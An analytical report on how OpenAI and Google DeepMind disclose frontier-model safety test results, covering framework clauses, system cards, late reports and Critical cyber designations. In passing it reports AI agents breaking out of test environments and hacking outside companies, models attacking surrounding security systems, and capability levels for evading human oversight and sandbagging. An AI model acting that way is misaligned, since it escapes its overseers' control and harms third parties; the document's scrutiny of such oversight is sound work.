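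Staff put the scores in a Capabilities Report, with any observations that affect how to read them, and send it to the Safety Advisory Group. The group can find that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", which may involve expert red-teaming, laboratory studies or outside evaluators. The group is supposed to weigh all the evidence, including how sound the tests were, rather than rely on the automated scores alone.

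For a model that needs safeguards, staff compile a Safeguards Report. It should describe how the deployment could lead to severe harm, the protections against each of these paths, how well the protections work, the risk that remains, and any limitations in the information. OpenAI considers malicious users and misaligned models separately. Protections against malicious users could include refusals, monitoring of use, and limiting access to trusted customers. OpenAI might address misalignment by arguing that the model lacks the autonomy to cause harm, or that monitors would catch it.

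The group then decides whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. One critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the attention to misaligned models in internal use. But it objected that OpenAI did not say how much assurance its safeguards must provide, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The objection also matters for publication, because a reader who learns that the safeguards were sufficient has no fixed standard to compare them with.

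The Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision, accepts any remaining risk, and appoints the group's members and chair. Members serve one-year terms, which the leadership can renew. OpenAI says the group cannot "filibuster", and leadership can also decide without it.

The board's Safety and Security Committee is above the leadership and can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. Version 2 does not require the committee to see either report before a launch, whereas Anthropic's 2025 policy had the company share its decision and report with the board before deploying. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI until 2021, joined the committee in September 2026. Christiano said that the world should judge all AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior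 and results", according to Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*.

It is less clear who writes the reports. The beta gave this work to the Preparedness team, but version 2 does not name a team. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

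OpenAI promises to document the reports made to the group, as well as the group's decisions and reasoning. Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive material. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, staff received such summaries without having to ask.

### The "Public disclosures" clause

OpenAI's main promise to the public is to release "information about our Preparedness Framework results". The clause does not mention the Capabilities Report or the Safeguards Report. OpenAI could satisfy this wording with either a table of scores for every test or a few lines of description. Anthropic's 2025 policy was somewhat more specific because it promised summaries of two named reports.

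OpenAI promises to publish the information "for major deployments", a term it does not define. It describes which deployments the framework covers, but seems to have chosen a different word here. Whether or not the difference is deliberate, OpenAI can test a model under the framework and then treat its deployment as too minor to require publication. The phrase also sets no deadline, so OpenAI could release a model in March, publish the results in June and arguably still keep this promise.

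The list of contents is more demanding. OpenAI says it will publish the scope of testing, the capability evaluations for each tracked category, its reasoning for the deployment decision, and any other context that was decisive "in the decision to deploy". Because the list covers each category, OpenAI cannot leave out the cybersecurity evaluations just because a model did alarmingly well on them. The last two items, though, apply only if OpenAI decides to deploy, so they don't require it to explain why its leadership kept a model in-house after reading a worrying Capabilities Report.

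The Safety Advisory Group's recommendation is not on the list either. If the group advised against a launch and the chief executive went ahead, OpenAI could publish the chief executive's reasoning without mentioning the advice. An employee who asked for the summary would learn of the disagreement, but an outsider might not.

OpenAI promises to publish information about safeguards only for a model "beyond a High threshold", and only about the safeguards it has implemented. It does not promise to publish the details of their effectiveness, the estimate of remaining risk or the list of limitations that the Safeguards Report should contain.

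OpenAI may redact or summarise the disclosures "where necessary, such as to protect intellectual property or safety". The words "such as" allow other reasons. OpenAI does not promise to mark the passages it removes, whereas Anthropic has promised to do so since July 2026.

Version 2 contains a few other publication duties, one of which can apply even when OpenAI is not releasing a model. If a competitor releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, but it must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also publicly acknowledge the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's, and share information to support its claim that they are. OpenAI's listed security practices for High models include periodic public summaries of security findings and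 audit results. For dangers it is still learning to measure, such as models that deliberately do badly on tests, OpenAI will share summaries of its findings "where feasible".

### Reports, findings and releases

In version 2 of the framework, OpenAI addresses both reports to the Safety Advisory Group and states in a separate clause what it will make public. Some press coverage gave the impression that OpenAI would publish the reports themselves. The company's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), made this an easy mistake. OpenAI wrote there that it had focused on "producing" Capabilities Reports, "formerly known as" the Preparedness Scorecard. Readers of system cards had seen the scorecard, so they could reasonably expect to see its successor.

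In the same announcement, OpenAI also promised to "continue to publish our Preparedness findings with each frontier model release". It said it had done this for GPT‑4o, o1, Operator, o3‑mini, deep research and GPT‑4.5, though the card for deep research came out some weeks after the product. The word "with" ties publication to the release date, whereas the framework sets no date. "Frontier model release" is narrower than "major deployments" in that it excludes internal use, but it may be broader in that it covers every frontier release, however minor OpenAI considers the deployment.

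| Case | Must OpenAI test it under version 2? | "Major deployments" (framework) | "Each frontier model release" (announcement) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New frontier model for the public | Yes | Publish, no date given, if the deployment is major | Publish with the release |
| New public model that OpenAI does not consider frontier | If it could plausibly reach a threshold that existing safeguards do not address | Publish only if the deployment is major | No duty |
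| New feature on an existing model, such as fine-tuning | If the old reports no longer reasonably apply | Publish only if the deployment is major | Probably no duty |
| Agent for internal use only | If it substantially advances the capability frontier | Unclear, since "major" does not exclude internal use | No duty |
| Model that OpenAI tests during development and never deploys | If forecasts suggest severe risk before release | No duty | No duty |

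The second row describes a real case. OpenAI released GPT‑4.1 without a system card the day before it published version 2, and said that the model was not a frontier model. The company decides which models are frontier and which deployments are major, so it largely controls when either promise applies.

A third wording followed a year later, when OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026. OpenAI (2026) said the document explains how it meets new legal requirements, while the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation". In the new framework, the company says it records the results of its risk assessments in a model report and publishes details "in system cards or in other reporting when a model launches". This applies to models covered by the relevant laws in California and the European Union. Like the 2025 announcement, the framework ties publication to a launch.

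OpenAI also says that it will decide every six months whether to update the model reports for its most capable models. It will not consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is less than a month away, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the European code. Anthropic's schedule, by contrast, requires a new public report at least every six months.

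### What the o3 and o4-mini card carried over

OpenAI released two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, on 16 April 2025, one day after it published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework. Their joint system card was the first under the new version. The Safety Advisory Group must have reviewed the results under the new rules before OpenAI made those rules public.

In the card, OpenAI states that the group found neither model had reached High in any of the three tracked categories. OpenAI then describes the tests in each category and gives scores, so a reader can see which biology tests it ran and how o3 compared with earlier models. Most of this is the sort of material that belongs in a Capabilities Report, but the card does not include the report the group reviewed.

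OpenAI also warned that, on several biology tests, its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Under the beta framework, a medium rating would have conveyed at least part of that. Disclosure now depended on OpenAI choosing to add the warning, because the determination alone would not have distinguished o3 from a model with no worrying results in biology.

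The clause did not require anything on safeguards here, because neither model was beyond High. OpenAI still used the card to describe some of its work on preventing biological misuse, but the description was far from a Safeguards Report.

### Astra: disclosure before release

On 6 August 2026, after several days of internal tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra, which it later released as GPT-6 Astra, had Critical cyber capabilities. It told the public the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), saying it thought transparency about such a shift was important. Version 2 did not require this disclosure, because its public disclosure clause concerns deployments and Astra was still in development.

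OpenAI had given early warnings before. In June 2025, it described how it was preparing as its models approached High in biology. In December 2025, it said in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* that it was planning as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity. Scores on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text, had risen from 27% for GPT‑5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max in November. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. By August 2026, it was giving early warnings fairly regularly, though it was still not required to.

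In its August warning, OpenAI gave the threshold and said that Astra's performance was strong enough to leave open whether the model met it, but published no scores. It described the steps it was taking, including isolated test environments, tighter protection of the model's weights, and monitoring of every use of Astra as an agent. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the stricter controls. The tighter security partly addresses the concern that such warnings attract thieves.

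When OpenAI announced the Critical designation on 1 September, it also published much of its evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recently revealed serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this test than GPT‑5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, while producing far less text, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a hardened browser's protections and ran commands on the computer, and it took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

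This is close to what a Capabilities Report would contain, and OpenAI published it before release. OpenAI also gave some evidence on safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT‑5.6 Sol. Astra did not refuse the other 8.5%, although OpenAI also uses classifiers and monitoring to catch misuse. In tests where a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned task, GPT‑5.6 Sol attacked them 56% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra never did.

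OpenAI promised to publish the detailed results of its safety, security and alignment testing in the system card at launch. The company began releasing Astra to selected customers on 3 September. By then, the public had known about a possible Critical rating for 27 days, but had known about the designation and its evidence for only two. This gave outside experts very little time to examine a claim that the safeguards suffice.

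There was also no published standard for judging Astra's safeguards. In version 2 of the framework, OpenAI had said it would halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. It also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but it made no such update before designating Astra as Critical. Even so, it restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra on 28 August and announced on 1 September that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release under the framework.

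In OpenAI's defence, it had slowed or paused much of its work in August while it tightened security. *Path to Astra*, posted on 1 September, has a section on the safeguards that Critical capabilities require against both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model. OpenAI published this section, which could be read as the missing specification, together with the finding that Astra had passed, so nobody outside the company could have used it to predict the outcome. The post does not mention the Safety Advisory Group or what it recommended.

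On the day of the announcement, Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported on a press briefing by Amelia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI. Astra was the first model the company had designated Critical. OpenAI would at first give only a group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cyber functions.

### The rewrite of 2026

Between the warning and the designation, OpenAI said it would change the framework. A month earlier, in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cyber test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the current framework. OpenAI said it would "evolve" the document to bring monitoring, alignment and security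 together across training and deployment.

The press described this as a rewrite. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the work was already under way. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped, and that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated it. OpenAI wrote in its own post that its monitoring had focused on internal deployments and the training runs it thought riskiest, and had not covered every run in which a model used tools.

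The incident began in a research environment, before any deployment. Version 2 allows OpenAI to test models at that stage but does not require it to publish anything about them. If the new framework covers training more fully, OpenAI will have to decide whether its promises to the public should cover training too. On 18 August it said only that it intended to involve external organisations and "share more of what we learn". It did not give a date for the new version or wording for a disclosure clause.

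No new version of the framework had appeared by early December 2026, so the April 2025 clause, which does not define "major deployments", remains in force. OpenAI has meanwhile described changes to its practice in other documents. On 18 November, it wrote that it had introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and that it was holding back a later model, GPT‑6.1 Astra. It also said that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. That wording is looser than version 2, in which the group reviews the Capabilities Report for every covered model, but OpenAI did not say that it was changing the rule.

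Two days earlier, OpenAI had signed agreements with four outside assessors who will work inside the company and publish some of their findings, as thezvi recounts in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, dated 30 November, called for shared industry standards that would require developers to show sufficient safeguards before passing successive capability thresholds. OpenAI also said it had decided to publish how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, had improved over time, although the figures were commercially sensitive.

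Version 2 commits OpenAI to review the framework at least once a year and "potentially" update it, but sets no deadline for publishing a new version. For its legal framework, however, OpenAI has promised to publish material changes and the reasons for them within 30 days.

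## Google DeepMind: model cards and Frontier Safety Framework reports

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, publishes a good deal about the tests it runs under its Frontier Safety Framework, but the framework does not require it to. The framework's only disclosure clause is about disclosure to governments and, in looser terms, to other organisations. Google reports to the public in model cards, technical reports and, since November 2025, separate reports on the framework's tests.

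### The disclosure clause, 2024 to 2026

Version 1.0 of the framework, dated 17 May 2024, did not commit Google DeepMind to disclosing results. The company wrote only that it was exploring when to alert outside bodies that a model had met a threshold. It added a clause on informing governments in version 2.0, on 4 February 2025, and has kept it since.

Google DeepMind published version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* on 22 September 2025 and version 3.1 on 17 April 2026. It rewrote much of the text for version 3.1, but in the disclosure clause, section 5.2, it changed only the spelling of "organisations" to "organizations". In the section before that, the company had promised to update the framework at least once a year, and it now promises to review it that often.

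Section 5.2 applies only if Google DeepMind concludes that one of its models is at a Critical Capability Level and that the danger to the public is "unmitigated and material". The company then says "we aim to share relevant information with appropriate government authorities" if doing so "will facilitate safety of frontier AI". This information "may include" the model's relevant characteristics, the design and results of the evaluations, and the plans for reducing the risk. Any sharing is subject to confidentiality, security and the protection of proprietary information.

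Google DeepMind has discretion at every step. The clause applies only if the company concludes that the danger is both material and unmitigated, so a test score alone does not trigger it. Even then, the company promises only to "aim" to share that conclusion. It decides which authorities are appropriate and what to tell them, and it has no deadline.

The word "unmitigated" also narrows the clause. Under the same framework, Google may release a model that has reached a critical level only after finding the remaining risk acceptable. The clause therefore seems to apply mainly to unreleased models, or to released models whose safeguards have failed. This makes it one of the few developer disclosure promises that do not depend on a launch. But it concerns dangerous capabilities rather than accidents, so it would not clearly cover an incident like the one described in Engadget's *Google's first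 Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'*. According to that article, The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2026 that Gemini models had escaped a test environment and hacked three companies.

Under Section 5.2, Google DeepMind "may also consider disclosing information to other external organizations" to promote shared learning, which could mean other AI developers or a research institute. The section does not mention the public. The framework therefore creates a weak duty towards governments and an option to tell other organisations, but no duty to publish.

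### Tracked and Critical Capability Levels

Google DeepMind sets a Critical Capability Level by working out the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and then the minimum abilities it would need. Version 3.1 has five of these levels:

- helping actors with low or medium resources to cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- giving enough help with high-impact cyber attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale
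- manipulating people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, a level the company still calls exploratory
- accelerating AI development substantially beyond its historical rate
- fully automating the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost

The company also sets an earlier alert threshold for each critical level. A model that meets this threshold may reach the critical level before the next full assessment, so staff must examine how close the model is and draw up a response plan.

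Tracked Capability Levels, which are new in version 3.1, concern harm that would be significant but not severe. Google added them to spot less extreme risks sooner, according to an April 2026 update to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). Of the two levels so far, one covers help with weapons that falls short of the critical level, and the other covers stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches the second if it understands its own deployment and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out the model seriously undermining human control.

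The stealth level has almost the same definition as Instrumental Reasoning Level 1 in version 3.0, which was an illustrative Critical Capability Level with no criteria for deciding whether the risk was acceptable. In version 3.1 the stealth level is a Tracked level, so Google must periodically assess the remaining risk and find it acceptable before external release or high-risk internal use. Section 5.2, however, applies only to Critical levels. Read literally, the government clause in version 3.0 could have covered a model that might undermine human control, but the clause in version 3.1 covers such a model only if it also reaches a Critical level.

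### The safety case and its approval

When a model reaches either kind of level, staff assess the risk that remains after safeguards. At a Critical level, they must also write a safety case explaining why the severe risks are now acceptable. A safety case for misuse can draw on how well the safeguards resist attack, how large the release will be, and past incidents. Staff may also consider whether a competitor already offers an equally capable model with weaker protections, since Google's release would then add less risk.

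Google may release a model externally only after "the appropriate governance function" determines that the remaining risk is acceptable. For the levels on AI research and stealth, the same review applies to high-risk internal deployments, such as using a model to build security infrastructure or automate research. Google DeepMind does not say who makes this decision. Its single paragraph on governance mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews "with escalation procedures". Anthropic and OpenAI both name the chief executive as a decision-maker, so outsiders at least know who is responsible.

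The framework does not require Google to publish the risk assessment, the safety case or the body's decision, or to announce that a model has reached a level. An outsider therefore cannot tell from the framework how much a decision depended on a comparison with competitors.

### Model cards, technical reports and framework reports

Google DeepMind says on its frontier safety web page that its safety reports contain the "full results" of its evaluations and its mitigation plans, and that its model cards contain summaries. It does not say which models will get a report, or when.

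Model cards are the shortest and most common of these documents. Google issues them for language, image, music and robotics models, as Google DeepMind's *Model cards* shows. For a frontier model, the card includes a summary of the framework tests.

Technical reports resemble academic papers and usually cover several models. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), for example, describes the 2.5 models and models from the 2.0 series, and much of it concerns architecture and performance. In April 2025, a Google spokesperson told Fortune that it would release a more complete safety report "once per model family". Kevin Bankston worried that Google might then stop publishing separate results for versions fine-tuned for coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the base model.

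In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, compared what companies had published. Its *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) credits Google with a "moderate level of detail" on weapons tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic with a "high level of detail" on Claude 4 Opus.

Google DeepMind published the separate framework report four months later, with Gemini 3 Pro. The detailed account of dangerous-capability tests moved to that report, and the model card now refers readers to it.

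### One example: the cyber tests of Gemini 3 Pro

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes tests of whether the model could do tasks at the level of an experienced cybersecurity professional. Staff used two sets of challenges built with an outside partner. The older set had 50 challenges, each testing one skill, such as writing an attack for a known flaw. Staff concentrated on the 12 hardest. The newer set had 13 simulations of complete attacks, in which the model had to complete several stages, such as scouting a network, breaking in, mapping what it found and breaking in again.

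Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. It solved none of the 13 complete attacks. Google concluded that the model had met the alert threshold but not the Critical Capability Level. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) reports all of this in one table row.

| | Model card (8 pages) | Framework report (25 pages) | In neither document |
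|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The name, "Uplift Level 1" | The full definition, and how staff modelled the cost of past attacks | – |
| Results | 11 of 12 and 0 of 13 | The same scores, with earlier models' results, number of attempts, tools and two shortcuts the model found | How far the model got in the 13 complete attacks |
| Outside tests | None for cybersecurity | A short summary: faster than people on some tasks, weaker on hard ones | The testers' names |
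| Determination | Alert threshold met, critical level not reached | The same, with reasons | Who approved the launch |
| Safeguards | General safety measures | Types of safeguard, and a claim that they substantially reduce the cyber risk | How often they stopped an attack |

The card gives the outcome, but readers need the report to examine it. For example, according to the report, the model took an unintended shortcut in two of the 11 successes. Google's experts counted both because they judged that the model could probably have solved the challenges properly.

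The appendix also lets readers check how Google counted successes. A challenge counts as solved if the model succeeds at least once in *N* attempts, so a model that succeeds on each attempt with probability *p* solves it with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If *p* is 1%, that probability is 53% for 75 attempts and 63% for 100. Google writes that it increased *N* for newer models, but it gives 100 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 75 for Gemini 3 Pro. However, Gemini 3 Pro got extra tools and more steps per attempt. Google warns that the models' scores are not strictly comparable.

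Google's report is weakest on the tests that decided whether Gemini 3 Pro had reached the critical level. The older challenges had become too easy to settle this, so Google relied heavily on the newer ones. It calls those results preliminary and reports little beyond the score of zero. A model that failed at the last stage of each attack would get the same score as one that failed at the first, even though it would be much closer to the threshold. thezvi criticised Google for not naming its outside testers, who might otherwise have confirmed the basic facts.

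### From Deep Think to Argon

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), published on 1 August, covers a version of Gemini 2.5 that spends longer reasoning. It refers readers to the technical report for more detail on the generally available 2.5 models. Google had no separate framework reports at the time and reported its cyber test scores in the model cards.

Google at first could not rule out that Deep Think had reached the critical level for weapons, but further analysis convinced it that the model had not. Google explained this change in November in the framework report on Gemini 3 Pro, so someone following Deep Think would have had to read another model's report to learn of it.

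That report also shows how a change of method can affect a determination. Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than Deep Think on some biology tests but did not meet the alert threshold for weapons, which Deep Think had met. Google had meanwhile revised its framework to focus on expected additional real-world harm rather than on capability alone. The Gemini 3 Pro card states only that the model did not reach the critical level, and does not mention the changed alert threshold.

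Google last updated its card for Gemini 4 Argon, the first Gemini 4 model, in October 2026. The card is 14 pages long and the accompanying report is 217, according to thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) devotes seven pages to the cyber assessment, compared with about three in the Gemini 3 Pro report. It also has separate sections on how well the safeguards withstand jailbreaks, for which the earlier report gave no figures. Some of the added length covers new subjects, including how far AI has automated research inside Google DeepMind and the risk of losing control of a model.

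The findings were also more serious. Google had reported that Gemini 3 Pro did not reach any critical level. For Argon, it wrote that "we cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching several significant capability thresholds", which were the Critical levels for cyber attacks and biological weapons and the Tracked level for stealth. Google said the report was longer because navigating the risks responsibly "requires greater transparency and accountability to the public".

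Google's wording leaves it unclear whether some of the framework's duties applied. Section 5.2 and the safety case requirement both concern models that have "reached" a Critical level, but Google wrote that it could not rule out that Argon was "approaching" one. Google had also added safeguards, so it could argue that the risk was no longer unmitigated. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon* reports that Google was taking part in a voluntary process that gives the US government access before release, so the government had another way to learn about the model.

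thezvi welcomed the added length but found many scores impossible to interpret and the table of thresholds confusing. He also objected that Google compared Argon sometimes with Gemini 3.8 Flash and sometimes with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so that Argon always came out ahead.

### Previews, experiments and limited releases

Google launched the preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, as Fortune (2025) reported, and published a short one in April 2025. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), updated on 9 May, stated that the company would publish the detailed technical report only after making the 2.5 series generally available, so people could use the preview before the full report was due.

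Google may publish less about experimental releases. Its list of model cards has none for Gemini 2.0 Pro, and Google explains in a footnote that it released the model "as an experimental model only".

Google must normally carry out a full assessment, which it calls a critical capability assessment, before the first external deployment of a new frontier model. A footnote to version 3.1 allows Google to skip this assessment for low-risk deployments, such as access for a small number of trusted testers. The governance body must first find that the risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a Tracked or Critical level. Google's stated reason for the exemption is that small, private deployments may pose substantially less risk than large or public ones. If Google uses the exemption, there may be no full assessment to publish.

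Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and released it first to governments and trusted partners in its Fairwind programme for cyber defence (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). It said it wanted feedback from early testers while it improved the safeguards. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described Google's approach to the model's safety on 13 October. The list of model cards gives the same date for Argon, but it includes only the latest update, so Google may have posted a card earlier. The full report is dated October, after the first partners had begun to receive the model.

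Google does not always publish a separate framework report for a widely available model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), a model card published in February, describes the model as Google's most advanced for complex tasks. In July, the company's frontier safety page still listed only the report for Gemini 3 Pro. The framework requires a new full assessment of a later version only if its abilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier finding that the risk was acceptable, and Google makes that judgement itself. Some later cards also rely on earlier ones. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* states that the company recently strengthened its frontier safety measures, but refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for more on the model's known limitations.

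## Public releases whose test results came late or not at all

When a company releases a model to the public, it may publish the test report late, leave out the dangerous-capability results, or publish no report at all. Some reports are both late and incomplete. The report on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, was three weeks late and left out the results that critics most wanted to see.

The same companies have also published on time. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) is dated 5 March 2026, the day OpenAI released the model. When Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison listed its model card among the launch documents. *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (Shao, 2026) gives 2 September 2026 as the release date of Gemini 3.8 Flash, and Google DeepMind gives the same date for the model's card.

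### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in late March 2025, and the version's label, 03-25, suggests the date was 25 March. On 2 April, when Google had still published nothing about the model's safety tests, a spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn that it had undergone "pre-release testing, including internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations", and that a report was "forthcoming".

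The spokesperson's statement also covered less than it seems to, because it mentioned development and assurance evaluations but not the tests under the Frontier Safety Framework. Google runs development evaluations during and after training. Staff outside the development team carry out assurance evaluations, which cover matters such as Google's content policies.

The model card appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the release. In it, Google DeepMind listed framework evaluations among the checks "held prior to release" but gave no results from them, so readers could not see how the model had done on any cyber or biology task. The company did report that the model's rate of content violations in text was 3.6 percentage points lower than that of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and that its refusals could still sound "preachy". Google promised further reports on dangerous capabilities, "including one coming soon".

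Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology called Google's six-page card for Gemini 2.5 Pro "meager" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). To explain the gaps, he suggested that Google might not have finished its safety tests before the launch, or might have finished them but adopted a policy of withholding the results until all its users had the model. Google replied that any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate". Meta's card for Llama 4, released around the same time, was about as short and drew similar criticism.

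By 9 May, 45 days after the release, Google DeepMind had published the framework results in a new section of the card. It reported that the model had reached no Critical Capability Level but had met the alert threshold for cyber attacks. In one set of hacking challenges, the model solved 75 of 76 easy ones, 10 of 13 medium ones and 1 of 13 hard ones. Google concluded that its models might reach the critical level "in the foreseeable future", and said it was preparing to test more often and speed up its protections. People had therefore used the model for up to six weeks before this warning was published.

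Google's two versions of the card don't settle whether Bankston's first suggestion is right. In April, the company wrote that the framework tests came before the release. In May, it dropped the words "prior to release" and described the framework tests separately, without dating them. It also wrote that its tests of Gemini 2.0 had given it confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level. If a model stays under the alert thresholds, its successors are meant to be unlikely to reach a critical level before the next round of tests. By that reasoning, Google could have launched Gemini 2.5 Pro before finishing its framework tests and still have followed its framework. Google may have changed the wording only because the card now covered two versions of the model, and outsiders would need the test dates to know.

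The second of those versions came out on 6 May. Kilpatrick (2025) explained in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* that Google released it "a couple of weeks early" to get it to developers sooner. The updated card followed three days later. Google repeated only part of the cyber tests, where the alert threshold had been met, and relied on the March results for everything else.

Google's framework did not require it to publish any of this. The relevant promises were the White House commitments of 2023, the Seoul commitments of 2024, and a voluntary G7 code of conduct from October 2023, under which companies would "publicly report" their advanced systems' capabilities and limitations. None sets a deadline in days, so Google had some room to deny breaking them. But the White House text calls for reports on new public releases, and a report published weeks later cannot help anyone decide whether to use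 the model at launch.

Google explained that the release was "experimental", according to TechCrunch's *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025). The article added that Google had been among the first to propose model cards, in 2019. Google later called the model a "preview". The longer technical report came in late June, about three months after the first release.

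In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust". Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, lists what they wanted from the company:

- a definition of deployment as the point when the public can use a model
- a set timetable for publishing safety evaluations with every future release
- the names of the government agencies and other outside bodies that test each model, and the exact timing of their tests

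The first of these would have settled most of the dispute, because Google could no longer have delayed a report by calling a publicly available model a preview. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and said that the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers check its models and that "Gemini 2.5 is no exception". In April, it had not answered when Nolan and Kahn asked whether British or American government bodies had evaluated the model.

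A delay of 22 days, like that of the first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, matters more as releases speed up. Shao noted that in the summer of 2026, Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash only about three weeks after Gemini 3.7 Flash. With a 22-day delay, the card for Gemini 3.7 Flash could have come out after its successor did.

### Deep Research and GPT-4.1

OpenAI released Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes long reports, in February 2025. The company published a system card weeks later, and Nolan and Kahn cited the delay as a sign that Google was not the only company falling behind. In April, OpenAI nevertheless listed Deep Research as an example of publishing findings with a release, which suggests that it uses "with" loosely enough to include a delay of weeks.

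OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 and said it would not publish a safety report for the model. The company said GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", because OpenAI's reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, did better on many benchmarks.

Kahn and Nolan pointed out that OpenAI was at the same time advertising GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o. OpenAI had tested GPT-4o for dangerous capabilities and found some risks, which it judged low enough for release. Nobody outside the company could tell whether the improvements in GPT-4.1 had raised those risks. The comparison with o3 and o4-mini was also hard to check on the day, because OpenAI did not release those models until 16 April.

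OpenAI could have answered these concerns without writing a full system card. If it had tested GPT-4.1 and found it weaker than o3 in biology, cybersecurity and AI research, it could have shown this in one table. If it had relied on the benchmark comparison instead of testing the model, it could have said so. OpenAI explained why it was not publishing a report but didn't say whether it had any test results.

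### Stronger versions without their own results

In 2026, the disputes were mostly about enhanced versions of models that did have a card. These versions use much more computing power on each question. They may, for example, work through a problem several times in parallel and choose the best answer.

OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.4 Thinking on 5 March 2026, but the system card it published that day covers only GPT-5.4 Thinking. Mahajan and a co-author (2026) looked for safety results for Pro and found none, as they report in *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*. They thought Pro was probably the best system in the world for several tasks relevant to catastrophic risk, including biological research and running cyber attacks. They said OpenAI might have tested Pro internally, but they would bet "significant money" that it had not tested Pro as thoroughly as GPT-5.4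 Thinking.

They had noticed the gap by accident. While evaluating another model, they spent $6,000 running LAB-Bench, a test of biological research skills, on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of the cheaper GPT-5.2 Thinking. The Pro version did much better than they expected. On questions about scientific figures, it scored 78.3% without tools, about the same as Claude Opus 4.6 with tools. When they tried to compare this with OpenAI's own safety results, they found that GPT-5.2 Pro, released on 11 December 2025, had no card either. They estimated that it had been the best model at at least some biology tasks with potential for misuse for eight weeks, until Claude Opus 4.6 came out on 5 February 2026.

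They softened their claims after readers responded. They had written that nobody else had commented on the problem, but then learned that critics had raised it over o3-pro in 2025. They also accepted that the Pro versions are probably the ordinary models with extra software around them. They thought it "highly unlikely" that GPT-5.4 Pro posed a catastrophic risk, largely because OpenAI's classifiers screen its use. Their main complaint was about the precedent, and about researchers getting a false picture of what the best systems can do.

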